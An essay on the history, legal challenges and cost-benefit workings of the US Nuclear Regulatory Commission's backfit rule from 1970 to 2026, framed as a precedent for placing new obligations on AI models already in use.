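# The US nuclear backfit rule as a precedent for new obligations on deployed AI models

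## How requirements on approved reactors grew, 1970 to 1985

The backfit rule, a US federal regulation (section 50.109 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations), governs when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) may change the terms for a nuclear reactor it has already approved. Congress created the NRC, which is led by five commissioners appointed by the president, in 1974 to take over the safety work of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The first version of the rule, issued in 1970, had very little effect. A second version, issued in 1985, required the agency to show that a change would improve safety and to weigh that improvement against the cost. Regulators who want to put new obligations on AI models already in use face a similar question, and they can draw on some fifty years of experience with the reactor rule.

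In this period a utility needed two approvals to build and run a reactor. For the first, a construction permit, it described the plant it meant to build, and NRC staff checked the design against the regulations. The permit then bound the utility to its commitments. Two or three years before construction ended, the utility applied for an operating licence, which the NRC granted if the utility had kept to the permit and there was reasonable assurance that the plant would not endanger the public. A backfit is a change to an approved reactor's equipment, design, procedures or organisation that results from a new or changed NRC rule or staff position. A reactor counted as approved once it had a construction permit, so the NRC could backfit half-built plants as well as running ones, and arguments about cost often mix the two kinds of backfit.

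### The rule of 1970

In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1987), an appeals court opinion on the later rule, the D.C. Circuit explained that the AEC wrote the first backfit rule because safety technology was changing quickly and it wanted a standard for deciding when an older plant had to adopt a new feature. The AEC could require a backfit if it found that the change would provide "substantial, additional protection which is required for the public health and safety" or for the common defence and security. It needed no such finding for a change that only brought a plant into line with its licence or an existing rule.

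The rule did little to restrain the agency in practice, because the agency invoked it only once. In 1973 the AEC ordered better protection systems at Indian Point Unit 1, north of New York City, and the owner closed the plant rather than pay for them. The count comes from *Process for Backfitting Changes in Nuclear Plants Has Improved* (1985), a detailed review of the period by the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor.

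The 1970 rule had little effect partly because it was poorly drafted. Its definition of a backfit covered only physical changes, not procedures or staffing. The rule gave no method for judging what counted as substantial, required no written analysis and did not mention cost. A better-drafted rule might still have changed little, because the NRC staff seldom needed to order changes. NRC regulations were general, and the details were in staff documents: regulatory guides, bulletins, "branch technical positions", and the Standard Review Plan, the staff's manual for judging applications. Officially, a utility could ignore these documents and comply with the regulations in another way. But the staff judged each application for an operating licence against the newest versions, which could be years newer than those used for the construction permit, and did much the same when reactors were due to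 restart after refuelling.

An idle reactor is very expensive. Utilities told GAO that agreeing to a change usually cost less than contesting it, and senior NRC officials acknowledged that the staff used this pressure. Since a utility that agreed had in some sense volunteered, the NRC did not have to make the finding of substantial protection. The agency's top staff officer estimated that the NRC transmitted new requirements in as many as 87 ways. Of the 29 backfits that GAO traced in detail, 7 came through regulations and 22 through staff documents.

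### Browns Ferry and Three Mile Island

In 1975 a seven-hour fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled critical safety systems, though the operators shut the plant down safely. The NRC had general fire criteria at the time but no document describing what a utility had to do to meet them. In 1976 its staff issued detailed standards as a branch technical position and pressed every operating plant to adopt them. Many utilities agreed and wrote the commitments into their licences. Some issues remained unresolved at about 20 plants, so in 1980 the commission issued a binding fire protection rule, Appendix R, for all plants with operating licences as of January 1979. Parts of the rule were stricter than the 1976 position, and utilities already partway through their modifications had to negotiate new agreements, which the industry called "backfits to backfits". Even so, NRC and industry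 officials both listed parts of the fire programme among the changes that had clearly made plants safer.

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979, led to requirements on a much larger scale than before. A valve stuck open and let water escape. Operators who misread their instruments then interrupted the flow of emergency cooling water, which uncovered the hot fuel. The NRC stopped issuing operating licences until February 1980 (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, 2026). Its staff collected every proposed response in an Action Plan, NUREG-0660. The NRC sent licensees the items from the plan that the commissioners had approved, with schedules, in a letter titled *Clarification of TMI Action Plan Requirements* (NUREG-0737, 1980).

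*Implementation of the TMI Action Plan* (Taylor 1990), a report by the NRC's executive director, listed 19,608 possible items across 114 licensed reactors, or 172 per reactor. Of these, 13,863 applied, or about 122 per reactor. The items varied widely in size, since a revised procedure and a new control-room display each counted as one. By the end of 1990 utilities had finished all but 180. *Status of Safety Issues at Licensed Plants* (NRC 1993) reported 61 still unfinished, 34 of them at Browns Ferry.

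The water-level gauge is one of the better-documented requirements. The reason for it was clear, since the operators at Three Mile Island had not known how much water covered the fuel during the accident. In 1980 the NRC required owners of pressurised water reactors, the type used there, to install gauges by January 1982. According to GAO, the agency had done no detailed technical analysis and did not know whether anyone could build such a gauge. Two utilities met the deadline, and the NRC rejected one of their systems. At the end of 1983, 21 of the 53 affected reactors had the equipment, but none was using it. Installation required drilling new holes in reactor piping and running as much as 200 feet of pipe. Leaks shut one plant for ten days, and installation at one plant cost $7 million.

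The instruments did not measure the core water level directly, and two members of the NRC's own advisory committee objected: "To sanctify an ambiguous indication of core water level is to play with fire." The NRC's executive director disagreed, and concluded after a full review in 1982 that additional instruments would bring substantial safety benefits. Indian Point 2 did not finish installing its instruments until June 1989 or later, and Taylor still counted 11 open items for core-cooling instruments in December 1990. These delays are rather strong evidence against setting a deadline before finding out whether the equipment will work, though only weak evidence that the instruments were a bad idea.

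The NRC had independently developed a similar concern. In 1981 its senior managers interviewed their counterparts at 12 utilities and reported that the pace of new requirements had "created a potential safety problem of unknown dimensions". Some utilities were putting off major maintenance to meet the agency's schedules.

### The GAO review of 1985

GAO conducted its review from September 1983 to April 1985. It wanted a representative sample of backfits but could not draw one because the NRC had never recorded which of its requirements were backfits. Instead, GAO started with the 12 backfits that utilities had reported at the most plants and added others that came up in interviews, for a total of 29. The cases therefore illustrate how backfitting went wrong, but they do not show what share of backfits was unjustified.

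The worst of these requirements applied to emergency diesel generators. Before 1977, utilities only had to start these engines once a month. A 1977 NRC guide called for them to reach full power within ten seconds, which GAO compared to starting a car and immediately driving it at highway speed. If an engine failed more than once in 100 tests, the utility had to test it every two weeks, then every week, then every three days. The tests wore the engines out, and in 1983 an NRC technical committee concluded that the requirements were reducing the reliability they were meant to ensure. In a smaller case, two plants installed instruments to monitor boron, a chemical that helps control the nuclear reaction, at about $100,000 each. The NRC later decided that the risk was not significant.

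By contrast, industry officials agreed that modifications to the torus clearly improved safety. The torus is a doughnut-shaped chamber that captures steam after an accident in older boiling water reactors. Tests between 1972 and 1974 showed that it might not withstand some of the accidents it was meant to handle, so the NRC required modifications at all 25 plants with this design.

GAO took its cost figures from what utilities had told an NRC task force about 35 of the older operating plants. The utilities had spent an average of $57.7 million per plant through 1982 and expected to spend another $37.2 million. Only $14.9 million of the $57.7 million was related to Three Mile Island. If the 35 plants were typical, utilities had spent about $5 billion on the 85 plants then in operation. These figures cover only direct costs. One utility official estimated that indirect costs, such as replacement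 power and extra staff, were at least as high. No comparable estimate of the benefits existed, so the total is not enough to conclude that the money was wasted.

GAO also sorted $343 million of spending at seven plants by reason. About 35 percent went to compliance work, which addressed possible departures from rules or commitments that already bound the plant. Another 23 percent went to deficiencies in approved designs, and most of the rest went to precautions beyond earlier NRC requirements. GAO thought the compliance work should not count as backfitting. Some utilities fairly objected, as one had spent over $3 million on studies of pipe-support bolts that found nothing wrong.

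The NRC had tried to reform itself before the auditors finished. From late 1981, a Committee to Review Generic Requirements screened proposals that would affect many plants. By the end of 1984 it had reviewed 103 items and recommended approving 12 as written, approving 55 with changes and rejecting 7. NRC staff often bypassed the committee. At one plant, they informally imposed a requirement that it had rejected twice. An internal NRC audit in June 1985 examined 22 requirements that the agency was tracking as backfits for individual plants, and found that utilities had been the first to identify all 22 as backfits.

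GAO called for three corrective measures:

- The NRC should define a backfit precisely enough to end the disagreement among its own staff, and the definition should cover new interpretations as well as new rules.
- Utilities should have to comply with a new requirement only when a designated official imposes it, on the basis of a documented analysis that demonstrates a substantial increase in protection.
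- The NRC should check periodically whether its managers and staff follow the procedure.

By December 1985, when GAO published, the NRC's new rule and procedures had largely met the first two. GAO judged it too early to say whether they had met the third.

### Ratcheting and the cost of reactors

Pro-nuclear critics call this history "regulatory ratcheting", meaning that the agency keeps adding requirements and seldom removes any. The classic statement is by the physicist Bernard Cohen, in *Costs of Nuclear Power Plants* (1990). By Cohen's figures, large plants finished in the early 1970s typically cost $170 million, plants of the same size finished in 1983 averaged $1.7 billion, and some late-1980s plants cost $5 billion. Consumer prices rose only by a factor of 2.2 between 1973 and 1983, so inflation explains a small part of the increase. Cohen attributes the rest to ratcheting, which by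 his account quadrupled the price of a reactor. Building time went from 7 years in 1971 to 12 in 1980, which roughly doubled the final cost, and the cost of the work itself, net of inflation, also doubled.

Cohen multiplies the two factors correctly, but it is doubtful that the regulator caused all of both increases. The doubling from delay is largely interest and price rises during construction, so it depends on borrowing rates as well as on who caused the delay, and Cohen's total does not separate these. Management also affected costs. Cohen's chapter compares labour costs at median plants with those at the best plants. The same federal rules applied to both, so requirements alone can hardly explain the gap.

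Falling productivity on site is another possible cause of rising costs. The Cato Institute's *Nuclear Power Costs* summarises research on 107 US plants from 1967 to 1978, whose costs more than doubled with each doubling of the country's nuclear capacity. The main problem was that workers were installing less concrete and steel per unit of time, and safety regulation accounted for about 30 percent of that decline. That is a substantial share of the lost productivity, though not of the whole cost increase, and most of the loss had other causes.

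In *Dismal Science Meets Dismal Subject*, Komanoff argued against the industry's forecasters but agreed with Cohen that regulation was expensive. Komanoff traced a sixfold growth in real costs to greater complexity, wider scope and regulatory surveillance. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) asks whether the heavier scrutiny of the 1970s made plants any safer. Regulation's effect on cost is still disputed, and the Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* accuses progressive supporters of nuclear power of denying that it was significant.

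Cohen's figures also describe new plants, most of them unfinished when the requirements changed. GAO's $57.7 million is the cost to plants already running. That is about a third of Cohen's typical early-1970s plant price, and a smaller share after adjusting for inflation. It is a large cost, but far less than a tenfold increase. Regulators considering new requirements for finished products should look mainly at the GAO figure.

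Much of the increase in requirements came before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Longstreth and colleagues report that the wait for a construction permit rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970, while the licensing and inspection caseload grew sixfold and the staff grew by half. The ruling in *Calvert Cliffs Coordinating Comm., Inc. v. Atomic Energy Comm'n* then forced the AEC to carry out environmental reviews, which added about two years to pending decisions. The court also faulted the agency for refusing to consider environmental backfits at plants that already held construction permits. By the mid-1970s, according to the pro-nuclear writer Devanney, build times were doubling and tripling and costs before interest had risen sharply. Utilities placed no new orders after 1978. The accident cannot have started these trends, but regulation in general may still have contributed,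 since requirements were tightening throughout the decade.

The Three Mile Island accident made things worse for plants under construction. Beaver Valley Unit 1 in Pennsylvania took six years from permit to licence, while Unit 2, which received its permit in 1974, took thirteen. During the review of Unit 2, its owner gave GAO a list of 15 requirements that it considered backfits but that NRC staff had never processed as such.

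Safety advocates answer that the accident and the earlier fire exposed real defects. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, told GAO that backfits had been necessary to bring plants up to the standards in force when the NRC licensed them. The 35 percent of spending that went to compliance partly supports this claim, and the torus is stronger evidence for it. President Carter's commission on the accident went further and faulted the NRC for not systematically considering whether older plants needed improvement. As the D.C. Circuit noted, the 1970 rule was criticized both for letting the agency do too little and for letting it do too much. Both complaints can be true, because the NRC kept no record of its backfits and had no way to rank them.

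## The rules of 1985 and 1988 and how the test works

The 1985 rule kept the old requirement that a backfit substantially increase protection, and added that the increase had to justify the cost. The NRC had started the process in September 1983 by asking for comments on two drafts, one by its Regulatory Reform Task Force and the other by the Atomic Industrial Forum, the industry's trade association. The rule took effect on 21 October 1985, and a court struck it down less than two years later. The NRC reissued it in 1988 with a short but important change, and the structure of that version is still in force.

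### Why the court struck down the 1985 rule

The dispute was about adequate protection, the level of safety that US law requires of every reactor regardless of cost. The 1985 rule exempted backfits needed to reach that level from the cost test. But in the explanation it published with the rule, the NRC said the exemption did not cover "new or modified interpretations" of the level. The NRC would therefore weigh cost before raising the level for plants it had already approved. The agency's lawyers confirmed this reading in court.

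The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) made a much broader argument against the rule, that the Atomic Energy Act barred the NRC from considering cost in any backfit decision. The D.C. Circuit rejected that argument in 1987 but vacated the rule anyway. It read the act as creating two tiers. Section 182(a) requires the NRC to ensure adequate protection, and the agency may not consider cost when it defines that standard or applies it to a plant. Section 161 separately authorises the agency to "minimize danger to life or property", which the court read as a power to require more than adequate protection. Because the NRC does not have to use that power, it may consider cost when deciding whether to do so.

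In barring cost from the lower tier, the court relied heavily on the fact that the act does not mention it. Congress had shown in the Flood Control Act of 1936 that it asked for a cost-benefit test when it wanted one. The closest Supreme Court case, from 1961, concerned whether money already spent on a half-built reactor could influence the decision on its operating licence, and the D.C. Circuit admitted that this holding was narrower than the question before it. More direct support came from a 1973 ruling in which the regulators had refused to balance safety against benefits, reasoning that a plant "is no safer because it is needed". The court also said that adequate protection does not mean zero risk.

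Judge Williams agreed that the rule was too unclear to stand, but thought the court had no reason to interpret section 182(a), since the NRC was not claiming a right to consider cost under that section. Williams imagined an energy shortage so severe that closing reactors would kill more people than the safety measure would save. In that case, a total ban on considering cost would itself be dangerous.

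Williams also gave the clearest argument for allowing the NRC to consider cost in the upper tier. A new safety feature may be cheap to build into a reactor from the start but very expensive to add to one already running. If the NRC could never consider cost, it would have to either require the feature at old plants at an unjustified price or let new plants go without it. A separate test for approved plants lets the agency raise the standard for new designs without imposing it on every old plant.

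### The 1988 rule and the second challenge

The revised rule of June 1988 was much like its predecessor, but it exempted from the cost test any action "defining or redefining" adequate protection, the point on which the NRC had lost. It also stated that the commission "shall always require" a backfit that is necessary for adequate protection.

UCS sued again. It wanted objective criteria for distinguishing backfits needed for adequate protection from those that go beyond it. Without them, the NRC could consider the cost of a necessary backfit by classifying it as one that goes beyond adequate protection. The D.C. Circuit upheld the rule in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1989). Congress had not defined adequate protection or told the NRC to define it, so the agency could decide what it meant case by case, using engineering judgement. The court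 also accepted that the question would seldom arise, because the NRC presumes that a plant that complies with its regulations provides adequate protection, unless new information overturns the presumption. Most disputes would therefore be about compliance.

That answer is legally sound, and UCS had conceded that adequate protection was an evolving standard. Its weakness is that the same equipment can be mandatory regardless of cost or subject to a cost test, depending on a classification that has no written criterion. The court decided only whether the rule was lawful on its face, and left misuse of the classifications to later lawsuits over particular decisions.

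UCS also complained that the rule's list of factors included minor costs, such as the NRC's own staff time, but omitted the savings from avoiding an accident. The court agreed that the list omitted these savings, but replied that the NRC also had to consider "any other information relevant and material". UCS further objected that the NRC's internal manual let a utility appeal at each stage of a backfit decision, while the public had no right to comment until the proposal became a draft rule or a licence amendment. The court held that it could not review the manual, and noted that anyone may petition the NRC to impose a backfit.

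### The sequence of decisions

As of July 2026, *§ 50.109 Backfitting* in the Code of Federal Regulations still follows the 1988 structure. But a presidential order of May 2025 requires the NRC to undertake a "wholesale revision" of its regulations (Federal Register, 2026).

NRC staff must first decide whether a proposal is a backfit at all. A change counts as one only if it results from a new or changed rule or staff position and comes after a cut-off date, which for a running reactor is the day it received its operating licence. *Backfitting Guidelines* (Allison, Conran and Trottier, 1990), an NRC handbook, lists what falls outside the definition: optional actions, administrative changes such as the number of copies of a report, requirements that Congress imposes by statute, and most relaxations of existing requirements. Requests for information also fall outside it, but the NRC normally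 has to justify the burden they impose.

NRC staff at every level are responsible for identifying backfits. If they miss one, the burden can shift to the utility, which has to file a claim. NRC surveys in 1989 and 1990 found that utilities feared the agency would think them unresponsive if they filed claims. Utilities also complained that NRC staff treated optional requests as requirements. The pressure that GAO had described in 1985 had evidently not disappeared. The rule has one direct remedy for this pressure, which is that the NRC may not withhold a licensing action while a backfit analysis is pending.

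If the proposal is a backfit, the staff consider whether the compliance exception applies. It covers changes needed to bring a plant into line with its licence, NRC rules or orders, or the utility's own written commitments. Under this exception, the NRC doesn't have to show that the change would substantially increase safety or that its cost is reasonable. It must still document its objectives, reasons and basis for using the exception, and the utility can appeal. Because written commitments count, a utility's past letters to the NRC can determine whether a change must pass a cost test.

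A change may instead be necessary for adequate protection, or may raise the level of protection that the NRC regards as adequate. In either case the NRC must again document its reasons, and cost is irrelevant to whether it acts. A utility may ordinarily choose among ways of complying or of reaching adequate protection, but if the NRC has to prescribe one, it may take cost into account.

When the NRC relies on any of these exceptions and must act immediately, it may write its evaluation afterwards. For improvements that go beyond adequate protection and compliance, it must do the backfit analysis first.

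Every other backfit must pass both parts of the general test: a substantial increase in overall protection, and direct and indirect costs that the increase justifies. A trivial improvement fails even if it is nearly free. The burden is on the NRC staff, who according to the NRC's *Regulatory Analysis Guidelines of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* must make "a positive showing" that a safety problem exists and that the backfit deals with it effectively. They must consider how to schedule the work around other NRC demands on the plant, along with whatever information is available on nine factors:

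1. the specific objectives of the backfit
2. the work the utility would have to do
3. the change in risk to the public from an accidental release of radioactive material
4. the effect on workers' exposure to radiation
5. installation and continuing costs, including downtime or construction delay
6. the safety effect of making the plant or its operation more complex
7. the burden on the NRC's own resources
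8. differences in the type, design or age of plants that affect whether the backfit is relevant or practical
9. whether the backfit is interim or final, and if interim, why the NRC should impose it on that basis

The sixth factor covers cases like the diesel generator tests. The NRC's executive director, or a delegate, must approve every analysis.

### How the NRC calculates costs and benefits

In the version of the guidelines that NRC staff sent to the commissioners in 2018, the calculation begins with a probabilistic risk assessment, a model of the ways a plant's systems can fail and how likely each is. The model gives the core damage frequency, the estimated chance per year of operation that the reactor's fuel is severely damaged. More elaborate assessments also estimate how often radioactive material would escape the containment building, and the resulting doses and property damage.

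For backfits that apply to many reactors, the staff first run a screen based on the NRC's safety goals, which describe a lower level of risk than adequate protection requires. If the remaining risk is low enough, the staff take the proposal no further, even if its benefits would exceed its costs. An earlier edition of the guidelines compared plants with what NRC staff call a "subsidiary goal" of one core damage event per 10,000 reactor-years, and also considered containment performance. Passing the screen is strong evidence of a substantial increase in protection, but the staff may not rely on it alone.

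Proposals that survive go on to a comparison in dollars. To make it, the NRC puts a price on radiation dose, measured in person-rem, a unit summed over everyone exposed. The price began in 1975 as an interim $1,000, although the studies before the commission ranged from $10 to $980 and it found no consensus among them. In 1995 the agency raised it to $2,000. The present value, which the NRC adopted in February 2022, is $5,200 per person-rem in 2014 dollars. It is the product of two numbers:

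$9.0 million × 0.00058 = $5,220, rounded to $5,200

The $9.0 million is the "value of a statistical life", an estimate of what society would pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one death. The NRC got it by averaging the figures used by the Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Transportation. The 0.00058 is the estimated chance of a fatal cancer per person-rem, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 0.00028 to 0.0010. The NRC tells its analysts to test their results at $2,600 and $7,800 as well. The price leaves out nonfatal cancers, so it understates the harm to health. An NRC listing updated in April 2025 still gives the 2022 document as the latest edition, though an analyst would first convert the figure to current dollars.

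Much of the cost of a backfit comes immediately, but most of the benefit comes later, so analysts discount future benefits. They usually do so at 3 and 7 percent a year, the two rates in the White House budget office's 2003 guidance on regulatory analysis.

### An invented example

Suppose a change to one reactor costs $3 million and cuts its core damage frequency by 1 in 100,000 per year. Core damage would expose the public to a total of 1 million person-rem, and the plant has 20 years left to run. Suppose also that the change passes the safety goal screen, which is uncertain because the reduction is only a tenth of the 1-in-10,000 goal.

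The change averts an expected 10 person-rem a year (0.00001 × 1,000,000), or 200 over the plant's remaining life. At $5,200 per person-rem, that is worth $52,000 a year, or $1.04 million in total before discounting. Discounting a constant yearly benefit over 20 years at rate r means multiplying it by (1 − (1 + r)^−20) / r. The multiplier is 14.88 at 3 percent and 10.59 at 7 percent, which gives present values of about $774,000 and $551,000. The backfit fails badly on health benefits alone, returning 18 to 26 cents per dollar spent.

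The table shows the benefit, in millions of dollars, under other assumptions. The $20 billion for plant damage, which includes clean-up and replacement power, is also invented and deliberately high.

| Assumption | Undiscounted | At 3% | At 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health benefit at $5,200 per person-rem | 1.04 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| Health benefit at $7,800 per person-rem | 1.56 | 1.16 | 0.83 |
| Health benefit at $5,200, plus $20 billion of averted plant damage | 5.04 | 3.75 | 2.67 |
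| Health benefit at $5,200, with five times the cut in core damage frequency | 5.20 | 3.87 | 2.75 |

The backfit's costs still exceed its benefits when a person-rem is valued at the top of the NRC's range, but counting damage to the plant can reverse that result. The change breaks even if an accident would destroy about $15 billion of value on site at a 3 percent discount rate, or about $23 billion at 7 percent. UCS was therefore right that omitting this damage from the list of factors mattered, even though it lost the point in court. The guidelines now list both onsite and offsite property among the factors to consider.

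A fivefold change in the risk estimate has a similar effect, and an error of that size is quite possible for accidents this rare. UCS had objected to reliance on such estimates too, and in 1988 the NRC said it did not intend to base backfit decisions wholly on them. In the last two rows of the table, the choice of discount rate decides the outcome. The age of the plant can also decide it. If the plant had only five years left to run, the original health benefit at 3 percent would be about $238,000, so the method tends to exempt old reactors from improvements it would require at younger ones.

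Many benefits, such as greater confidence in a plant's margin of safety, cannot be quantified and so are left out of the calculation. Under the guidelines, analysts should describe these benefits and decision-makers should weigh them. The guidelines also provide for proposals that do not suit numerical risk assessment and must rest on engineering judgement. In the invented example, the guidelines would allow decision-makers to approve the backfit on health grounds, but they would have to believe that the unquantified benefits were worth at least $2.2 million at a 3 percent discount rate.

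## How the rule has been used and disputed, 2011 to 2026

The station blackout rule of 1988 is an example of a backfit that passed the cost test. A station blackout is the loss of alternating-current power from both the grid and a plant's emergency generators. The NRC estimated that preparing for one would spare the public 145,000 person-rem of radiation exposure and cost the industry about $60 million. That is roughly $414 per person-rem, well below the $1,000 at which the agency then valued avoiding one. The rule required plants to cope with a blackout for only a limited time, typically four or eight hours. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan for days, and three reactors melted down. The NRC then had to decide what to require of about 100 American reactors that it had already approved.

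### The orders of 2012 and 2013

In March 2012 the commissioners issued three orders that did not have to pass the cost test. One required every plant to have portable pumps, generators and other equipment that could keep fuel cool through a long blackout. Another required reliable vents at the 31 boiling water reactors with Mark I and Mark II containments, so that operators could relieve pressure before the containment failed. The NRC classed both as necessary for adequate protection. It used its power under the 1988 rule to redefine adequate protection, without claiming that the plants had been unsafe the year before.

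The remaining order required better water-level gauges in the pools that hold spent fuel. At Fukushima, uncertainty about the pools had distracted people managing the accident. The commissioners exempted the order from the backfit rule altogether, rather than classing the gauges as necessary for adequate protection or relying on the cost test. The rule is the NRC's own regulation rather than a statute, so it binds the agency less firmly than its wording suggests.

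In June 2013 the NRC replaced the vent order with a stricter one that also required the vents to work after the fuel had melted. This time it justified the added requirement as a substantial increase in protection that was worth its cost.

| Measure | Decision | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| Portable equipment for long blackouts | Ordered, 2012 | Adequate protection |
| Reliable containment vents | Ordered, 2012 | Adequate protection |
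| Gauges for spent fuel pools | Ordered, 2012 | Exemption from the backfit rule |
| Vents that work after core damage | Ordered, 2013 | Substantial increase, justified by cost |
| Faster removal of spent fuel from pools | Rejected, 2014 | Failed the general test |
| Filters on vents, or equivalent strategies | Dropped, 2015 | Failed the general test |
| Protection of portable equipment against updated hazards, as a general requirement | Dropped, 2019 | Not shown to be necessary for adequate protection |

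### Filtered vents and spent fuel

A vent that protects the containment also releases radioactive material, and several European countries require filters to catch most of it. In November 2012 the NRC staff recommended filters for the 31 reactors, at an estimated cost of roughly $15 million per reactor, against about $2 million for an unfiltered vent that could survive a severe accident. The staff acknowledged that the benefits they could put in dollars did not cover the cost, but argued that other benefits made up the difference. These included an extra layer of defence if the risk estimates were wrong and more freedom for operators to vent early.

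The commissioners did not accept this. In March 2013 they required the stronger vents but not filters, and told the staff to study other ways of limiting a release. They also asked for guidance on how much unquantified benefits should count. By 2015 the staff had done further analysis and estimated that the risk to individuals was far below the NRC's safety goals, and the commissioners ended the work on a filtering rule.

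The decision on spent fuel followed a similar course. If a pool lost its water, recently used fuel could overheat and burn. Moving older fuel into dry casks sooner would leave less in the pool to burn. An NRC study of a reference plant found that a severe earthquake would lead to a release at most about once in 10 million years. The staff concluded that faster transfer would not pass the test, and in May 2014 the commissioners agreed by four votes to one, with Chairman Allison Macfarlane dissenting.

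Edwin Lyman of UCS, with Michael Schoeppner and Frank von Hippel, criticized this analysis in *Nuclear safety regulation in the post-Fukushima era* (2017). They objected that the NRC had left out terrorism and that its main estimate excluded damage more than 50 miles from the plant. They thought a large fire could cause $2 trillion of damage, while moving the fuel would cost about $50 million per reactor.

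The distance limit is a serious flaw, but correcting it does not settle whether the transfer is worth its cost. At one fire in 10 million years, $2 trillion of damage comes to an expected $200,000 a year, or about $3 million over 20 years at a 3 percent discount rate. Even if the transfer prevented all of that damage, fires would have to be about 17 times as likely for it to break even. They might be that likely, because the NRC's frequency came from one plant and one type of earthquake, and nobody has a reliable frequency for sabotage. The answer therefore depends mainly on how likely a fire is, the estimate that is hardest to check against experience.

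The screen that comes before the cost comparison can also reject a proposal whose main benefit is to prevent the loss of land and homes, however large that loss would be. It uses the NRC's safety goals, which concern an individual's risk of prompt death within one mile of the plant and of fatal cancer within ten miles. Evacuation can keep both risks low even when an accident makes a large area uninhabitable.

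### What the 2019 rule left out

The NRC also had to turn its emergency orders into a permanent regulation. After Fukushima, it had told utilities to recalculate the floods and earthquakes each site might face, since many of the original estimates were decades old. The staff's December 2016 draft would have required utilities to protect their portable equipment against the recalculated floods and earthquakes.

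In January 2019 the commissioners removed that requirement by a vote of three to two. The final rule, published that August, made the portable equipment and the pool gauges permanent requirements. The majority held that the NRC had not shown that every plant needed the extra protection, and that the staff could address individual sites in ongoing reviews. Many utilities had already adapted their equipment to the new estimates. The dissenting commissioners, Jeff Baran and Stephen Burns, thought it made little sense to gather better information about hazards and then not require plants to prepare for them.

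The dissenters had the stronger argument about general rules, because a voluntary measure can lapse when a plant changes owners or cuts its budget. The majority's approach was still defensible for sites where the new estimates differed little from the old ones. The commissioners had also relied on voluntary action in 2015, when they dropped a proposal to require written guidelines for managing a melted core because utilities already had them under an industry initiative.

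### Byron and Braidwood

Operators had the opposite complaint, that NRC staff could avoid the cost test by calling a new demand a matter of compliance. The clearest case began in October 2015, when the staff told Exelon, then the largest US reactor operator, that its four reactors at Byron and Braidwood in Illinois did not comply with the regulations.

The dispute was about safety valves on the pressuriser, the tank that controls pressure in a reactor's cooling system. If emergency pumps started by mistake, they could fill the tank, and valves meant for steam would have to pass water. The NRC staff thought a valve might then stick open, which would turn a fairly minor event into a loss of coolant. But the NRC had accepted Exelon's analysis of the valves in 2001, when it approved an increase in the reactors' power, and again in 2004. The staff now said those approvals were mistaken and invoked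 the compliance exception, so they prepared no backfit analysis.

Exelon appealed to the office that had made the decision and lost. It then appealed to the NRC's executive director, Victor McCree, who appointed a review panel. The panel consulted the NRC's explanation of the 1985 rule, which had limited the exception to cases where a plant failed to meet known standards because of "omission or mistake of fact". New interpretations of compliance did not qualify. The panel found that the earlier reviewers had made no such mistake and that the staff in 2015 had taken a stricter view of the evidence needed. McCree ruled for Exelon in September 2016, though the staff could still seek the change under the general test.

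The NRC then rewrote Management Directive 8.4, its internal guidance on backfitting. The 2019 version instructs staff who use the compliance exception to identify the standard that applied at the time of approval and the omission or mistake that led to the violation. It also covers what the NRC calls "forward fitting", in which staff attach a new demand to something the operator has asked for, such as a licence amendment. The demand must be directly connected to the request and essential to the staff's decision on it. These conditions address a form of the pressure that GAO described in 1985.

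The Byron and Braidwood dispute is good evidence that an operator can enforce the limits of the exception, but weaker evidence that the limits usually hold. It took eleven months and two appeals, and a smaller company might have paid for the change instead. The outcome also has a drawback for safety, because a regulator that comes to doubt its own past judgement must now show a factual error or pass the cost test before acting.

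### The critics

In *Fukushima* (2014), David Lochbaum and Edwin Lyman, both then at UCS, and the journalist Susan Stranahan set out the safety case against the rule. They argued that cost-benefit analysis had long kept the NRC from requiring protection against severe accidents. Almost no measure can pass if the agency's models give the accident it would prevent a very low probability, and those models leave out much of what goes wrong in real accidents. The history of the vents supports their argument. In 1989 the NRC encouraged owners of Mark I reactors to install hardened vents but relied largely on voluntary action, so the designs varied and the agency had to revisit them after the Fukushima accident.

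A defender of the test can reply that every regulator has to reject some improvements, and that money and staff time spent on a very unlikely accident can't be spent on likelier ones. Precautions can also do harm, as the backfits that wore out diesel generators did. This is a good answer to the claim that cost should never count, but it does not address the complaint that errors in the models can decide the result.

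Pro-nuclear critics object first to the exceptions to the rule's cost test. By the industry's own estimate, US utilities spent about $4 billion on upgrades after Fukushima, and the largest requirement never had to pass that test. Adequate protection has no fixed definition, so three commissioners can exempt an expensive programme by voting that it is necessary for adequate protection. Jim Devanney traces the problem to incentives, since the public blames a regulator for accidents but not for power plants that never get built. Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) describes a related complaint from operators after Three Mile Island, who felt that an emphasis on prescriptive standards was distracting them from significant safety issues. Congress took up such complaints in the mid-1990s, and in 2000 the NRC adopted the Reactor Oversight Process, a new plant inspection system based more on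 performance.

Some of the $4 billion would have been spent without the order, because the industry itself had proposed the portable-equipment strategy and companies were already buying pumps and generators. It is also hard to argue that the NRC should have had no way to act quickly after three meltdowns. The critics' point about the missing definition is stronger, and UCS made the same point from the opposite side in court in 1989.

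Pro-nuclear critics also say that the rule does nothing about requirements set before approval, which matter most to anyone building a new plant. For example, the aircraft impact rule of 2009 required designers of new reactors to assess the crash of a large airliner and add features to limit the damage. The NRC did not apply it to existing plants, which avoided a major retrofit, so new designs took on a cost that their older competitors did not have. In 1987, Judge Williams had defended treating new plants more strictly than old ones. Doing so usually makes economic sense, but it gives the agency less reason to be careful about what it requires of new designs, because no operating company yet has to pay.

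### Executive Order 14300 and the proposals of 2026

President Trump ordered the general rewrite of the NRC's regulations in Executive Order 14300, signed on 23 May 2025. Section 5(f) calls for "stringent thresholds" for when the agency may demand changes to a reactor's design once construction has begun. The order set deadlines of nine months for proposed rules and eighteen months for final ones.

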